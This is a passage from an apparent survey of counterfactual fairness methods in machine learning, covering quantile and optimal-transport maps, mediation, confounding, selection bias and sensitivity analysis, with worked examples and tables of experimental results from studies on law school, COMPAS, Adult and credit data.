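The last three rows differ only in the units of measurement. In the original units, scores vary more than schooling, so changes to scores dominate the squared distance, and the joint map gives almost the same result as correcting scores first. Multiplying schooling by 100 makes schooling dominate, and Carla overtakes Dina. Fernandes Machado and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Carlier, Galichon and Santambrogio that sequential maps are limits of joint maps, and these rows are consistent with it. An analyst who uses the joint map to avoid choosing a causal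 order therefore has to choose units instead, and those units may be unrelated to how schooling affects scores.

Joint and sequential maps also differ in how they are computed. Finding an exact joint map between two large samples is slow, and the solution covers only the people in those samples, so mapping a new applicant requires interpolation. Sequential maps handle one variable at a time, so the work grows in proportion to the number of variables. But they need good estimates of each variable's distribution given its causes, which are hard to get when a variable has many causes.

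### When the methods agree

All these methods give the same answer if people's ranks on the different variables are related in the same way in both groups. Separate maps keep every rank, so they then reproduce the other group's joint distribution. Ranks among similar people also stay the same, so the sequential maps agree in either order. The joint map agrees by a theorem that De Lara and colleagues rely on. For continuous variables, only one map onto the other group's distribution is the gradient of a convex function (the slope, in every direction, of a bowl-shaped surface), and that map is the joint optimum. A set of separate increasing maps always has this form.

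An analyst can check this condition. The students' example doesn't meet it because the noise in the scores varies more in group 1. If the noise varied equally in both groups, even the joint map would give Carla 50 and 580, whatever the units.

Linear models with additive noise meet the condition, since changing groups moves everyone by the same amount. De Lara and colleagues prove that the joint map then gives the true counterfactuals if the attribute is independent of the noise and is not affected by anything in the data. They regard this as a reason to use the joint map when the causal model is unknown. But in a linear model the mean shift gives the same answer with much less work, so the result only weakly supports using the joint map for other models.

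They also give a case where the joint map fails. The group does not affect the first variable. The second variable is only noise in group 0, but in group 1 it is noise plus the square of the first variable. A person in group 0 with values of 2 and 5 would therefore have had 2 and 9 in group 1. A sequential map that starts with the first variable gets this right. The joint map cannot, because it is the gradient of a function and so has symmetric cross-effects. If a person's first value influences their new second value, their second value must influence their new first value equally. The joint map therefore changes some people's first value, even though the group does not affect it.

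### Sequential transport and the order of variables

Sequential transport, proposed by Fernandes Machado and colleagues, is the chain of quantile maps from the previous section, described in terms of optimal transport. Their algorithm estimates the distributions at each step by giving most weight to the people whose causes are closest to the required values.

The assumed order of the variables can change a counterfactual prediction. In simulated data with two variables, one person has a predicted chance of 18.2%. The person's counterfactual chance is 61.4% if the first variable affects the second, 56.3% if the second affects the first, and 56.5% under the joint map.

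The two orders would also give an applicant opposite answers about which variable mattered more. Changing only the group lowers the prediction by 10.7 percentage points. Correcting the first variable first adds 15.6 points, and correcting the second then adds 38.2. In the reverse order, correcting the second variable adds 14.5 points, and correcting the first then adds 34.2.

The results differ because each order preserves a different pair of ranks. If schooling is matched first, Carla keeps her low rank on schooling and her very high rank on the test among students with the same schooling. If the score is matched first, she keeps her moderately high rank on the test and her very low rank on schooling among students with the same score. Both pairs describe her accurately, but they lead to different counterfactuals when schooling and test scores are related differently across the groups.

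Averages cannot show which order is right. Fernandes Machado and colleagues applied three methods to law school data to estimate how much a Black student's predicted chance of an above-median first-year grade would rise if the student were White. With a predictor that uses race, the average rise was 38.1 points with Plečko and Meinshausen's software, 37.3 with the joint map and 37.2 with sequential transport. These averages are close because any method that reproduces the White students' joint distribution must give the same average, however it matches Black students with records. The small differences come from estimation and from how well the graph fits the data.

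### Direct and indirect effects for one person

Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2026) use sequential transport for mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment or attribute into an indirect part that passes through mediators and a direct part that does not. Their method estimates these effects for each person, whereas traditional methods usually estimate population averages.

Write x for a person's actual mediators, x* for the corrected ones, and μ₀ and μ₁ for models that predict the outcome in each group. For a person in group 0,

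indirect effect = μ₀(x*) − μ₀(x)

direct effect = μ₁(x*) − μ₀(x*)

Suppose the outcome is a first-year mark. The model for group 0 is 10 + 0.5 × schooling + 0.05 × score, and the model for group 1 adds 5 marks. Under group 0's model, Carla's actual record of (40, 480) gives 54 marks and her corrected record of (50, 600) gives 65. Under group 1's model, the corrected record gives 70. Her indirect effect is therefore 11 marks and her direct effect is 5. Correcting schooling alone would raise her mark to 59, so 5 of the 11 marks come from correcting schooling and 6 from then correcting her score.

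The middle term, μ₀(x*), describes someone who is treated as a member of group 0 but has the record of a member of group 1. No one can observe Carla in that position. The model can estimate this term only if group 0 includes enough people with records like her corrected record.

The paper tests the method on 200 simulated datasets, each with two numerical mediators, one mediator with three categories and a yes-or-no outcome. Sequential transport and the joint map gave similar average effects, though those from sequential transport varied slightly less. As with the law school data, this similarity was to be expected and is not evidence that the figures for individuals are right.

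The paper also applies several methods to the COMPAS data, where the outcome is reoffending within two years. Non-White defendants' average predicted chance of reoffending falls by 8 percentage points when their records are replaced with the corresponding White records and the model for White defendants is used. Sequential transport attributes 6 of these points to the mediators and 2 to the direct difference. The joint map gives 6 and 3. Plečko and Meinshausen's software gives 0 and 3, even though it follows the same graph as sequential transport and also matches ranks. The records contain counts of offences and a category for the charge, so different handling of ties and categories may be part of the reason. The paper does not present these figures as causal effects of race, because unmeasured factors may affect both race and the mediators.

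### Decisions repeated over time

Some systems make a series of decisions about the same person, and each decision can affect the next. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends quantile matching to this setting. Reinforcement learning uses records of past decisions to find a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on a person's current state to maximize total reward over time.

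Zhang and colleagues' motivating case is PowerED, a study of 207 patients at risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Each week for 12 weeks, a program chose between a short automated call, a longer one and a call from a counsellor. The state was the patient's reported pain and how much it interfered with their life, and the reward was higher when the patient reported less risky use of the medication. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. A program that used these reports without adjustment could give Hispanic patients fewer calls from a counsellor.

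The method corrects states and rewards step by step:

1. In the first week, find the patient's rank on each state variable within their group, and read off the value at that rank in every other group.
2. In each later week, find the patient's rank among members of their group who had the same state and received the same call the week before.
3. Read off the value at that rank in the other group, among people who received the same call and whose previous state matches the patient's counterfactual one.
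4. Correct each week's reward in the same way, given that week's state and call.

The policy then uses a list of the patient's states in every group, including their own, and learns from the patient's average reward across the groups, weighted by group size. A patient and their counterfactual self have the same list, so they get the same decision, apart from estimation error.

An example shows why the history matters. Suppose first-week pain has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with a mean of 4 in group 0 and 5 in group 1. After everyone receives the same call, the second week's pain is

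Group 0: 1 + half of the first week's pain + noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for the noise

Group 1: 2 + half of the first week's pain + noise, with a standard deviation of 2 for the noise

A patient in group 0 reports 2 and then 4. Her first report is two standard deviations below average, so it becomes 3. Her second is two standard deviations above the value of 2 predicted from her first report, so it becomes 2 + 1.5 + 4 = 7.5. A quantile map that used only the second week's reports would give 6.3, because it would not account for how unusual the increase was.

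The method requires each state variable and reward to have a single noise term that pushes it in the same direction in every group. This is Chen and colleagues' condition for the quantile map, applied at every step. Zhang and colleagues consider the condition plausible if the noise is the pain a patient feels, since more pain should raise the reported score in any group. It is less plausible if the noise combines influences that have opposite effects in different groups.

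They compared policies on the PowerED data by estimating how often a weekly decision would change if the patient's attribute were different.

| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 45% | 46% | 66% | 35% |
| Leaves the attribute out | 17% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| Quantile map that ignores history | 17% | 20% | 14% | 17% |
| Step-by-step correction with additive noise | 14% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
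| Step-by-step quantile map | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The step-by-step quantile map did best for education and ethnicity, but for sex it did slightly worse than leaving the attribute out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have had little connection with reported pain, so that errors in estimating the correction outweighed its benefit. Since nobody knows the patients' true counterfactuals, the researchers calculated these percentages from the step-by-step quantile map's own estimates of them, which may favour that method.

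The correction appears to reduce total reward only slightly, but the data are too limited to support a firm conclusion. The estimated total reward was between 56.9 and 57.5 for every policy, including one that chose calls at random.

The counterfactual also keeps the counsellor calls a patient actually received. If an earlier policy gave women fewer calls, a woman's counterfactual record as a man still contains her smaller number of calls and any effect this had on her pain. The method can make the next decision fair in Zhang and colleagues' sense, but it does not undo the effects of earlier unfair decisions.

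## Confounding, selection and unmeasured mediators

Even if everyone would keep their rank in the other group, the quantile map must take the new value from the right distribution. The examples so far have used the other group's observed scores. This is correct only if the people in group 0 would have had the same distribution of scores as group 1, had they belonged to it. That can be false because of how people come to be in a group or in a dataset.

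### Common causes of the attribute and the score

As before, X₁ is the score a person would have in group 1. The map assumes that X₁ has the same distribution in both groups:

P(X₁ ≤ x | A = 0) = P(X₁ ≤ x | A = 1)

The same must hold for X₀. Statisticians call this ignorability. A randomised trial guarantees it, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that almost all the causal models they found in research on counterfactual fairness assume ignorability without randomisation. The assumption follows from two routine modelling choices, which are to treat the noise terms as independent of each other and to assume that nothing causes both the protected attribute and another variable.

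Fawkes and colleagues accept ignorability as an approximation for birth sex in a country's whole population, because chance largely decides a child's sex. They do not accept it for race, because a child's race is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood, which affect almost everything measured later.

In the running example, the mean score is 450 in group 0 and 500 in group 1. Suppose that 30 of those 50 points come from childhood neighbourhoods, and that changing a person's group would leave their neighbourhood as it was. The people in group 0 would then have averaged 470 if they had belonged to group 1. If their scores also had the same spread as group 1's, someone in group 0 who scored 530 would have scored 570. The map gives 600 because it counts the whole 50-point gap as an effect of group.

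If the data include neighbourhood, the analyst can rank people among others from the same neighbourhood. In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) require ignorability only among people with the same recorded background. They also assume that each mediator has a single noise term and that, within a group, the mediator either always rises or always falls as the noise increases. They prove that, under these assumptions, only two counterfactual values are possible, one at the same rank and one at the mirror-image rank. For a score of 530 in the original example, these are 600 and 400. They train several networks to generate counterfactuals and penalise the predictor using the network that makes it look least fair. This protects against a reversed order but doesn't correct for a common cause missing from the data.

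Data can refute some causal models. Kusner and colleagues note that if the model is correct, a predictor that uses only recovered noise terms should satisfy demographic parity. This check cannot detect confounding in quantile matching, because a predictor based on within-group ranks passes whether or not group membership and the score have a common cause. A better check is to compare the groups on characteristics that group membership could not have affected. If the groups differ, there is probably a common cause.

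It is also unclear what a counterfactual for race should change. If race is a social category bound up with historical differences in resources, perhaps the correction should include family wealth and neighbourhood, but Fawkes and colleagues doubt that the counterfactual then has a clear meaning. If race is instead a fixed trait separate from those circumstances, the counterfactual is clearer but ignorability fails. Adding the parents' race to the protected attributes raises the same problem for the parents. Silva replies that counterfactual fairness never required analysts to protect the causes of a protected attribute, and that choosing which attributes to protect is a value judgement.

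In Rho and colleagues' causal graph, the racial gap in COMPAS risk scores comes entirely from common causes. They still think the gap is unfair, because the outcome is an algorithm's score and nobody knows everything that connects it to race. A quantile map would remove the gap, but under their graph the corrected scores would not be counterfactuals.

### Common causes of a mediator and the outcome

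Correcting mediators one after another also requires assuming that no unmeasured factor affects both a mediator and the outcome. Yang and colleagues call the usual version of this assumption sequential ignorability and list its failure as a limitation of their method.

*Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders* (2021) uses the example of a study in which gender affects income both directly and through occupation. Suppose an employer treats job grade as a resolving variable, so it wants to correct only the direct effect of sex on pay. Each grade adds 3,000 to pay. Ambition, which is equally common among men and women but is not recorded, raises both grade and pay, so people one grade higher earn 5,000 more in the data. Men are two grades higher on average and earn 20,000 more.

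The true direct effect is 20,000 − 2 × 3,000 = 14,000. The employer would estimate 20,000 − 2 × 5,000 = 10,000, so it would leave 4,000 of unfair difference in place. The estimate is too low because a woman who reaches the same grade as a man has overcome a disadvantage, so she is probably more ambitious. Her ambition raises her pay and hides part of the discrimination.

If the equations are linear and the noise has the same distribution in both groups, correcting both grade and pay still adds the right total of 20,000, because the errors cancel. The hidden cause does more harm when an analyst tries to separate acceptable effects from unacceptable ones. The analyst can't detect the error from the pay records, because a true effect of 5,000 per grade with no hidden cause would fit them equally well. To address this, the 2021 paper proposes inferring the hidden cause from proxies, recorded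 variables that partly reflect it.

### When only some people apply

Most datasets in fairness research cover people who applied for something, were arrested or met some other condition. Ignorability can hold in the whole population but fail among these people.

Fawkes and colleagues imagine a law school applicant with a disability that halves the time she can study. If she has still finished college, taken the entrance exam and done well enough to apply, she is probably exceptional, and she would have done exceptionally well without the disability. But a causal model that is fitted to applicants and assumes independent noise gives her the counterfactual record of an average applicant without the disability.

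To see the size of the error, suppose exam scores are normal with a standard deviation of 100, and a mean of 400 for people with the disability and 500 for everyone else. Only people who score above 500 apply. The applicant scored 550, and everyone would keep their rank in the full population.

| | Whole population | Applicants only |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with the disability | 400 | 553 |
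| Average score without the disability | 500 | 580 |
| Her rank among people with the disability | 0.933 | 0.579 |
| Her mapped score | 650 | 580 |

Her counterfactual score is 650, but an analyst who has data only on applicants would calculate 580. Applicants with the disability are the top 16% of their group, while the other applicants are the top half of theirs. Matching ranks within these two sets treats them as equally selective and makes the disability appear to lower scores by 27 points on average instead of 100.

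In this example, the analyst could correct the error by finding out what share of each group applied. She is in the top 42% of applicants with the disability. Those applicants are the top 16% of their group, so she is in the top 6.7% of everyone with the disability. Applicants without the disability are the top half of their group, so the top 6.7% of that group are the top 13.4% of its applicants, and their lowest score is 650. This correction works only because everyone above the cut-off applies.

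The repair often fails in the other direction. An applicant without the disability who scored 550 would have scored 450 with it and would not have applied. In all, 68% of the applicants without the disability would not have applied if they had had it, so the data contain no one who resembles their counterfactual selves. Similarly, Fawkes and colleagues point out that most men at college in the 1950s would probably not have gone if they had been born female.

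Selection does no harm if it is random or depends only on the group. A survey that includes every woman with the disability and one in ten of the others would still show each group's distribution correctly.

### Silva's reply

Silva says the disability example puzzles him, because a counterfactually fair predictor is one way to recognise such a candidate. He considers two candidates with the same score, one with the disability and one without, and assumes that nobody would score lower without the disability. The predictor uses the scores each person would get with and without the disability, and a higher value of either raises the prediction. The candidate with the disability therefore ranks at least as high as the other.

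With the numbers above, a simple predictor of this kind averages each applicant's two scores. The woman with the disability gets (550 + 650)/2 = 600, while an applicant without it who also scored 550 gets (450 + 550)/2 = 500, so Silva is right that the definition rewards her.

But the objection concerned counterfactuals estimated from applicants, which give her 565 and the other applicant 540. She is still ahead, as Silva's argument requires, but by 25 points instead of 100. An applicant without the disability who scored 600 would get 582 and overtake her, although the correct counterfactuals would give him 550 and her 600. The example is therefore a good objection to fitting the model to applicants, but not to counterfactual fairness itself. Silva agrees that selection bias is extremely important, and adds that it often differs between the training data and the people a predictor later assesses.

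### Detecting selection in the data

Fawkes and colleagues derive a check for selection. Suppose ignorability holds in the population. For it to hold among the selected people too, anyone in group a must satisfy

chance of selection = (selection rate in a ÷ selection rate in a′) × chance of selection had they been in a′

The last probability can't exceed 1, so ignorability fails among the selected if any kind of person in group a has a higher probability of selection than the ratio of the two rates. In the disability example, the ratio is 0.159/0.5 = 0.32, but people with the disability who score above 500 are certain to apply.

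They calculated the ratio for women relative to men in three datasets common in fairness research, using population figures to estimate the selection rates. The ratio is 0.475 for Adult, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census database. Adult includes everyone in the census who meets fixed conditions, such as working some hours and earning more than 100 dollars a year. A woman who meets them is certain to be included, so the assumption fails. The ratio is 0.753 for the law school data and 0.421 for German Credit. For these two datasets, an analyst has to judge whether any combination of characteristics gives women a chance of inclusion above the ratio.

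A dataset that passes the check may still have selection bias. The check also assumes ignorability in the whole population, so it is better suited to sex than to race.

Fawkes and colleagues reject two other interpretations of the applicants-only counterfactual. The first limits it to people who would have applied whichever group they belonged to, but nobody can identify those people. The second supposes that an applicant's sex changed at the moment of applying, but her grades and exam score were already fixed by then, so there would be no reason to correct them.

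Selection also affects the link between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that, without confounding, a valid statistical test of parity also tests counterfactual fairness. This can fail among selected people. The predictor that averages a person's two true scores is counterfactually fair, but it gives an average of 603 to applicants with the disability and 530 to the others, so forcing parity on these applicants would make the predictions less fair.

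### Mediators nobody measured

Data can be representative but lack a mediator. For example, a university may know an applicant's exam score but not how much preparation she had. Boustani and Bothmann (2026), in *Rank-Preserving Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Mediators*, show that correcting only the outcome in such cases can remove the gap between groups but still rank individuals in the wrong order.

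Suppose an exam score is the sum of points from skill and points from preparation, and the two are independent. Skill has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 60 in both groups. Preparation adds 50 points on average in group 0, with a standard deviation of 25. In group 1, where some families pay for a lot of tutoring, it adds 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 80. Total scores then have a mean of 450 and a standard deviation of 65 in group 0, and a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 in group 1.

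| | Ella | Fran |
|---|---|---|
| Points from skill | 440 | 470 |
| Points from preparation | 75 | 50 |
| Actual score | 515 | 520 |
| Corrected by mapping the score alone | 600 | 608 |
| Corrected by mapping preparation, then adding skill | 620 | 570 |

Ella's preparation is one standard deviation above her group's average, which is worth 180 points in group 1. Fran's is average, which is worth 100. If both kept their skill and their rank on preparation, Ella would be 50 points ahead in group 1, but mapping the score alone puts Fran ahead. As with Carla and Dina, the two groups' corrected scores still match, so comparing the groups' scores would not reveal the mistake.

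Boustani and Bothmann propose Causal Mediator Flows, a model that infers the missing mediator from proxies. If the mediator is preparation, the proxies might be the number of practice tests a student took or whether her school offered a course. The model resembles an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses many variables into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct them. It is also a normalising flow, which converts a complicated distribution into a simple one, such as a normal distribution, through exactly reversible steps. The model uses the inferred mediator to imitate a correction along each arrow of the causal graph, instead of correcting the score in one step.

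Suppose the university has a proxy for preparation in which half the variance is error, and the proxy happens to be exactly right for both women. The university can't know this, so it combines the proxy with each woman's score to estimate how much of the score came from preparation. Ella's expected corrected score is then 602 and Fran's is 582. The order is right, but the difference is 20 points instead of the correct 50.

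Boustani and Bothmann report that modelling the hidden mediator improved the reconstruction of the fair ranking in preliminary simulations and a study of law school data, and gave useful measures of uncertainty. The simulations are the stronger evidence that the reconstruction improved, because nobody knows the true counterfactual order of real law students.

The method depends on the quality of its proxies. *ALM-MTA* (2026), a paper on measuring what inspires people to post content online, lists three conditions for a proxy of a hidden mediator. The proxy must correlate strongly with the mediator, have no separate path to the outcome, and vary enough to reflect changes in the mediator. It also notes that no one can measure the correlation directly, because the mediator is hidden. In fairness problems, the proxy should also mean the same thing in both groups. If schools in one group record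 fewer of the practice tests their students take, the model will underestimate those students' preparation.

An analyst with good proxies still needs the earlier assumptions. *MediEncoder* (2026) infers hidden mediators from many noisy measurements but still assumes that no unmeasured factor confounds the effects. *RAPSEM* (Morelli, Faleh and Brandt, 2025) avoids the usual assumption about confounding by using a rank-preserving model, so it is little help to an analyst who already doubts rank preservation.

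### Sensitivity analysis

An analyst who can't rule out hidden confounding can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much a given amount of it would change the conclusions. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) introduced such tools for counterfactual fairness. The analyst chooses how strong the confounding might be, and the method finds the worst fairness violation that confounding of that strength could cause. One procedure handles confounding between two variables quickly, and another uses numerical optimisation for larger models.

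In *Causal fairness under unobserved confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) object that those tools assume additive noise and do not cover hidden causes of the protected attribute. Their method allows an unmeasured factor to affect the attribute and also the outcome, a mediator or a recorded background variable. It limits the attribute's average effect along each causal path, which is a weaker aim than giving each person the same prediction as their counterfactual self.

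The strength of the confounding is measured by a number Γ ≥ 1. Among people with the same recorded background, Γ is the largest ratio allowed between how common a hidden factor is in one group and how common it is in the other. If Γ = 1, the factor is equally common in both groups and there is no confounding. If Γ = 2, it can be up to twice as common in one group as in the other. The method calculates the smallest and largest effects consistent with the data and Γ, then trains a predictor whose worst-case effects stay below a limit set by the user.

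Schröder and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a yes-or-no outcome and hidden confounding. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on two effects, averaged over five runs. Both effects would be zero for a fair predictor.

| Predictor | Direct effect | Effect through the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if there is no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
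| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

Ignoring the confounding left a direct effect of about 0.05, although this varied a lot between runs. For drug offenders in a US survey of prison inmates, an ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the worst-case model predicted similar lengths. The survey can't show whether the worst-case model is fair, because the true amount of confounding is unknown.

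The result is only as reliable as the choice of Γ, which has to come from subject knowledge or rough rules based on the data. An analyst with no basis for choosing Γ can raise it until the conclusion changes, then ask whether a hidden factor that strong is plausible. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung and Kang, 2026) derives bounds on causal effects without a sensitivity parameter like Γ. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, 2026) bounds counterfactual quantities when the analyst does not know the direction of every arrow in the graph. Worst-case bounds can be too wide to help with a decision, so *Beyond Bounds* (Kim, Cho and Lee, 2026) supplements them with a probability that the predictor is fair. That probability depends on the analyst's prior beliefs about the hidden variables.

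A simple sensitivity analysis for quantile matching needs no special software. For the person in group 0 who scored 530, the earlier range of 560 to 590 came from varying the correlation r between people's two scores from 0.6 to 0.9. If up to 30 points of the gap between the groups might also come from common causes, the range becomes 530 to 590. At the bottom of that range, belonging to group 1 would not have changed the person's expected score.

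## What the experiments show

Experiments on quantile matching can check whether the groups end up with similar predictions, or whether each person gets the value they would have had in the other group. Comparing groups requires only predictions and group labels, but checking individuals requires counterfactual values, which no real dataset contains. Similar predictions across groups are weak evidence that each individual's value is correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that a university could satisfy demographic parity by admitting only the women who had faced fewer barriers, so women who had faced more would still miss out.

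Most of the published scores date from 2019 to 2023 and come from logistic regressions and random forests. They show how the corrections compared with the alternatives of the time, but they don't show how accurate a predictor could be now.

### A simulated lender with a known fair world

In a simulation, researchers can create each person's record in a fair world and compare it with the corrected record. Bothmann and colleagues did this in 2023 for their residual method and for fairadapt, the software for Plečko and Meinshausen's algorithm. They simulated loan applicants using the causal graph of the German Credit example, in which sex affects the loan amount, savings and credit risk, but not age. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each time with 10,000 applicants for training and 1,000 for testing. Women made up 31% of the applicants.

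In each run, the researchers trained one predictor on the original data, one on the corrected data and one on the fair world's data. They then compared men's and women's average predicted chances of being a good risk. To check individuals, they calculated how much the correction changed each person's prediction and how much the true fair world would have changed it, then correlated the ranks of the two changes. A correlation of 1 would mean the method perfectly ranks people by how much they lose from discrimination.

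| Causal graph | Method | Gap before correction | Gap after correction | Middle 95% of runs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Residual method | 11.2 points | −0.2 points | −1.5 to 1.2 | 0.89 |
| Correct | fairadapt | 11.2 points | 0.1 points | −2.7 to 2.9 | 0.81 |
| Wrong | Residual method | 17.2 points | 3.6 points | 2.0 to 5.1 | 0.95 |
| Wrong | fairadapt | 17.2 points | 5.6 points | 2.4 to 8.8 | 0.82 |

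With the correct graph, both methods removed the gap on average. The residual method varied less from run to run and ordered individuals better, but Bothmann and colleagues gave it the advantage of regressions with the same mathematical form as the equations that generated the data, a form a real lender would not know. Fairadapt had to learn the relationships using quantile regression forests with default settings. Savings and credit risk are also yes-or-no variables here, which fairadapt corrects partly at random, and this probably lowered its rank correlation. Fairadapt's corrected savings differed detectably from the fair world's in 28% of runs, compared with 0.4% for the residual method.

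In the runs with a wrong graph, sex also affected age, but the correction assumed that it did not. Both methods therefore left age unchanged, and the part of the effect that came through age remained in the predictions. About a fifth of the gap remained with the residual method and about a third with fairadapt. The rank correlations still rose, so a high correlation does not indicate that the graph is right. Bothmann and colleagues attribute the rise to the greater amount of discrimination in these runs.

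When men were mapped onto women instead, the residual method left an average gap of 0.7 points and kept individuals in much the same order as before. The paper concludes that the direction has no relevant impact and recommends mapping the smaller group onto the larger one. However, the residual method did worse in this direction in the paper's appendix, which counts on how many of five measures, such as accuracy and false positive rate, men and women are within about 5% of each other. The method passed an average of 4.7 of the five checks when it mapped women onto men, but only 2.5 when it mapped men onto women. fairadapt passed 4.3 either way.

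The simulation cannot test the assumption that ranks are preserved, because Bothmann and colleagues built the fair world by giving each woman the values at her rank in the men's distributions. The 0.89 measures how well the method recovers such a world from limited data, not how close that world is to what would have happened to anyone.

In the running example, if the correlation r between people's two scores were 0.5, even a perfectly estimated quantile map would give scores whose rank correlation with the true counterfactual scores was only 0.48, although the gap between the groups would still be zero. A simulation could include people whose two scores are imperfectly correlated, and Boustani and Bothmann's 2026 simulations do so in one respect, by adding a mediator that the analyst cannot see.

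### Finding the people most disadvantaged

Bothmann and colleagues also propose comparing predictors trained on the original and the corrected data to find the people whom discrimination harms most. They tried this on the German Credit data, with 800 people for training and 200 for testing.

The residual method's four largest increases in the predicted chance of being a good risk all went to women aged 20 to 22. One of them, aged 22, had requested a loan of 1,567 and had small savings. Her corrected record had a loan of 2,095 and larger savings, and her predicted chance rose from 58% to 79%. The four largest increases from fairadapt went to women aged 24 to 37, and the largest was from 49% to 77%.

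The paper calls the two sets of results comparable because both suggest that young women are the most disadvantaged, but no one appears on both lists. This lack of overlap may be acceptable for describing a pattern, but not for deciding whose application a lender should review.

All eight women had small savings in the original data and larger savings after correction. Savings changed more than any other input under both methods. With fairadapt, chance partly determines whose savings entry changes, so a second run could produce a different list.

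Some people's predictions changed even though their records did not. Under fairadapt, a 74-year-old man's predicted chance fell from 80% to 71% although his age, loan and savings stayed the same. The two predictors were trained on different data, so they weighted age and the other inputs differently. Part of a woman's increase may have the same cause, so the full increase is not a measure of discrimination against her.

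The accuracy figures are too uncertain to favour either method. On the original data, the predictor was right for 71% of men and 71% of women. After the residual correction, it was right for 70% of men and 75% of women, and after fairadapt, for 72% of men and 69% of women. The test set probably contained about 60 women, so the rise from 71% to 75% amounts to two or three people. The 75% also measures agreement with corrected outcomes, not with what the women actually did.

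The data do not establish who suffered discrimination. Bothmann and colleagues say they chose the causal graph for illustration, not because evidence supports it.

### Group gaps and accuracy

Plečko and Meinshausen mainly tested whether fairadapt could close the parity gap between groups without losing too much accuracy. The parity gap is the difference between the groups' shares of favourable predictions.

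One simulation had five mediators, each a quarter of a point lower on average in one group, and an outcome that became more likely as their sum rose. At first none of the mediators was treated as resolving, then one was added at a time until all five were. Accuracy and the parity gap both increased, while the difference in calibration between the groups shrank. The simulation's equations imply that an ideal predictor's parity gap would rise from zero to 22 percentage points. The choice of resolving variables therefore controls the trade-off between demographic parity and calibration, as the theory predicts.

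Closing the gap also depends on estimating the distributions well. In a simulation with curved relationships between the variables, linear quantile regression had trouble removing the gap, while forests and neural networks performed well. Training on original or corrected labels made little difference when there were no resolving variables.

Plečko and Meinshausen used two real datasets, COMPAS and Adult. The protected attribute is race in COMPAS and sex in Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Women in Adult are more likely than men to be Black or in their early twenties, although sex should not affect race or age. To remove these differences, they kept only White people and sampled men to match the women's ages, which left 26,052 of the 48,842 records. This balanced race and age but did not undo the selection by work and earnings that Fawkes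 and colleagues later described.

The experiments used 20 splits of each dataset, with three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. The comparison included an ordinary random forest, a forest without the protected attribute, and two methods designed for demographic parity, reweighing and reductions. Reweighing gives each combination of group and outcome its own weight in training. Reductions searches for weights that keep the gap below a chosen limit.

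On Adult, no other method beat fairadapt on both accuracy and the parity gap. On COMPAS, reweighing did slightly better, and the loosest version of reductions did about as well as fairadapt. In a separate comparison that treated some variables as resolving, fairadapt and an earlier path-specific method from 2019 both removed discrimination with what Plečko and Meinshausen describe as a small loss of accuracy. Neither was better on both measures, but fairadapt took 23 seconds on Adult and the earlier method took 396 seconds.

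These experiments measure only group gaps. Reweighing uses no causal graph and produces no fair twins, yet it matched or beat fairadapt on COMPAS. Any case for using fairadapt there therefore has to rest on its other features, such as support for resolving variables and a corrected record for each person.

A 2025 comparison by Leininger and colleagues has the same limit. They tested fairadapt and the residual method on a simulation and on US mortgage applications, training a series of predictors under increasingly strict fairness constraints. A stricter constraint should reduce accuracy if the data still contain group differences, because it stops the predictor from using them, but not if a correction has removed them. On data corrected by either method, stricter constraints did not reduce accuracy.

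This check is useful because it doesn't require access to the true fair world. But it can't show whether each person received the right record. Suppose an analyst replaced every woman's record, including her outcome, with that of a randomly chosen man. Men and women would then have the same distribution of inputs and outcomes, so the data would pass the check, even though a woman's corrected record would contain no information about her.

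### Measuring unfairness to individuals

Chen and colleagues tried to measure individual unfairness on real data. For each person in the test set, they used the quantile map to estimate the record that person would have had in each group, then calculated a prediction for each record. The average gap in the table below is the mean difference between the predictions for two groups, for the pair where it is largest.

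Another measure relies less on exact ranks. It compares each person's prediction with the average prediction for members of another group whose rank on every input is within five percentage points of that person's. The table gives the largest gap for any person. The loan data cover 203,656 applications to a lending app, with sex and age as the protected attributes. The income data come from the Adult dataset and the reoffending data from COMPAS, both with sex and race as the protected attributes.

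| Data | Predictor | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Uses the attributes | 3.92 | 16.4 | 87.5% |
| Loans | Leaves them out | 1.30 | 14.0 | 87.5% |
| Loans | Mean shift | 0.11 | 13.3 | 87.4% |
| Loans | Quantile map | 0.07 | 12.3 | 87.4% |
| Income | Uses the attributes | 27.79 | 91.5 | 76.1% |
| Income | Leaves them out | 23.38 | 84.2 | 76.0% |
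| Income | Mean shift | 2.28 | 71.5 | 75.9% |
| Income | Quantile map | 0.22 | 74.7 | 76.0% |
| Reoffending | Uses the attributes | 22.74 | 60.9 | 57.4% |
| Reoffending | Leaves them out | 14.06 | 58.9 | 57.3% |
| Reoffending | Mean shift | 0.54 | 48.5 | 56.0% |
| Reoffending | Quantile map | 0.27 | 40.1 | 56.1% |

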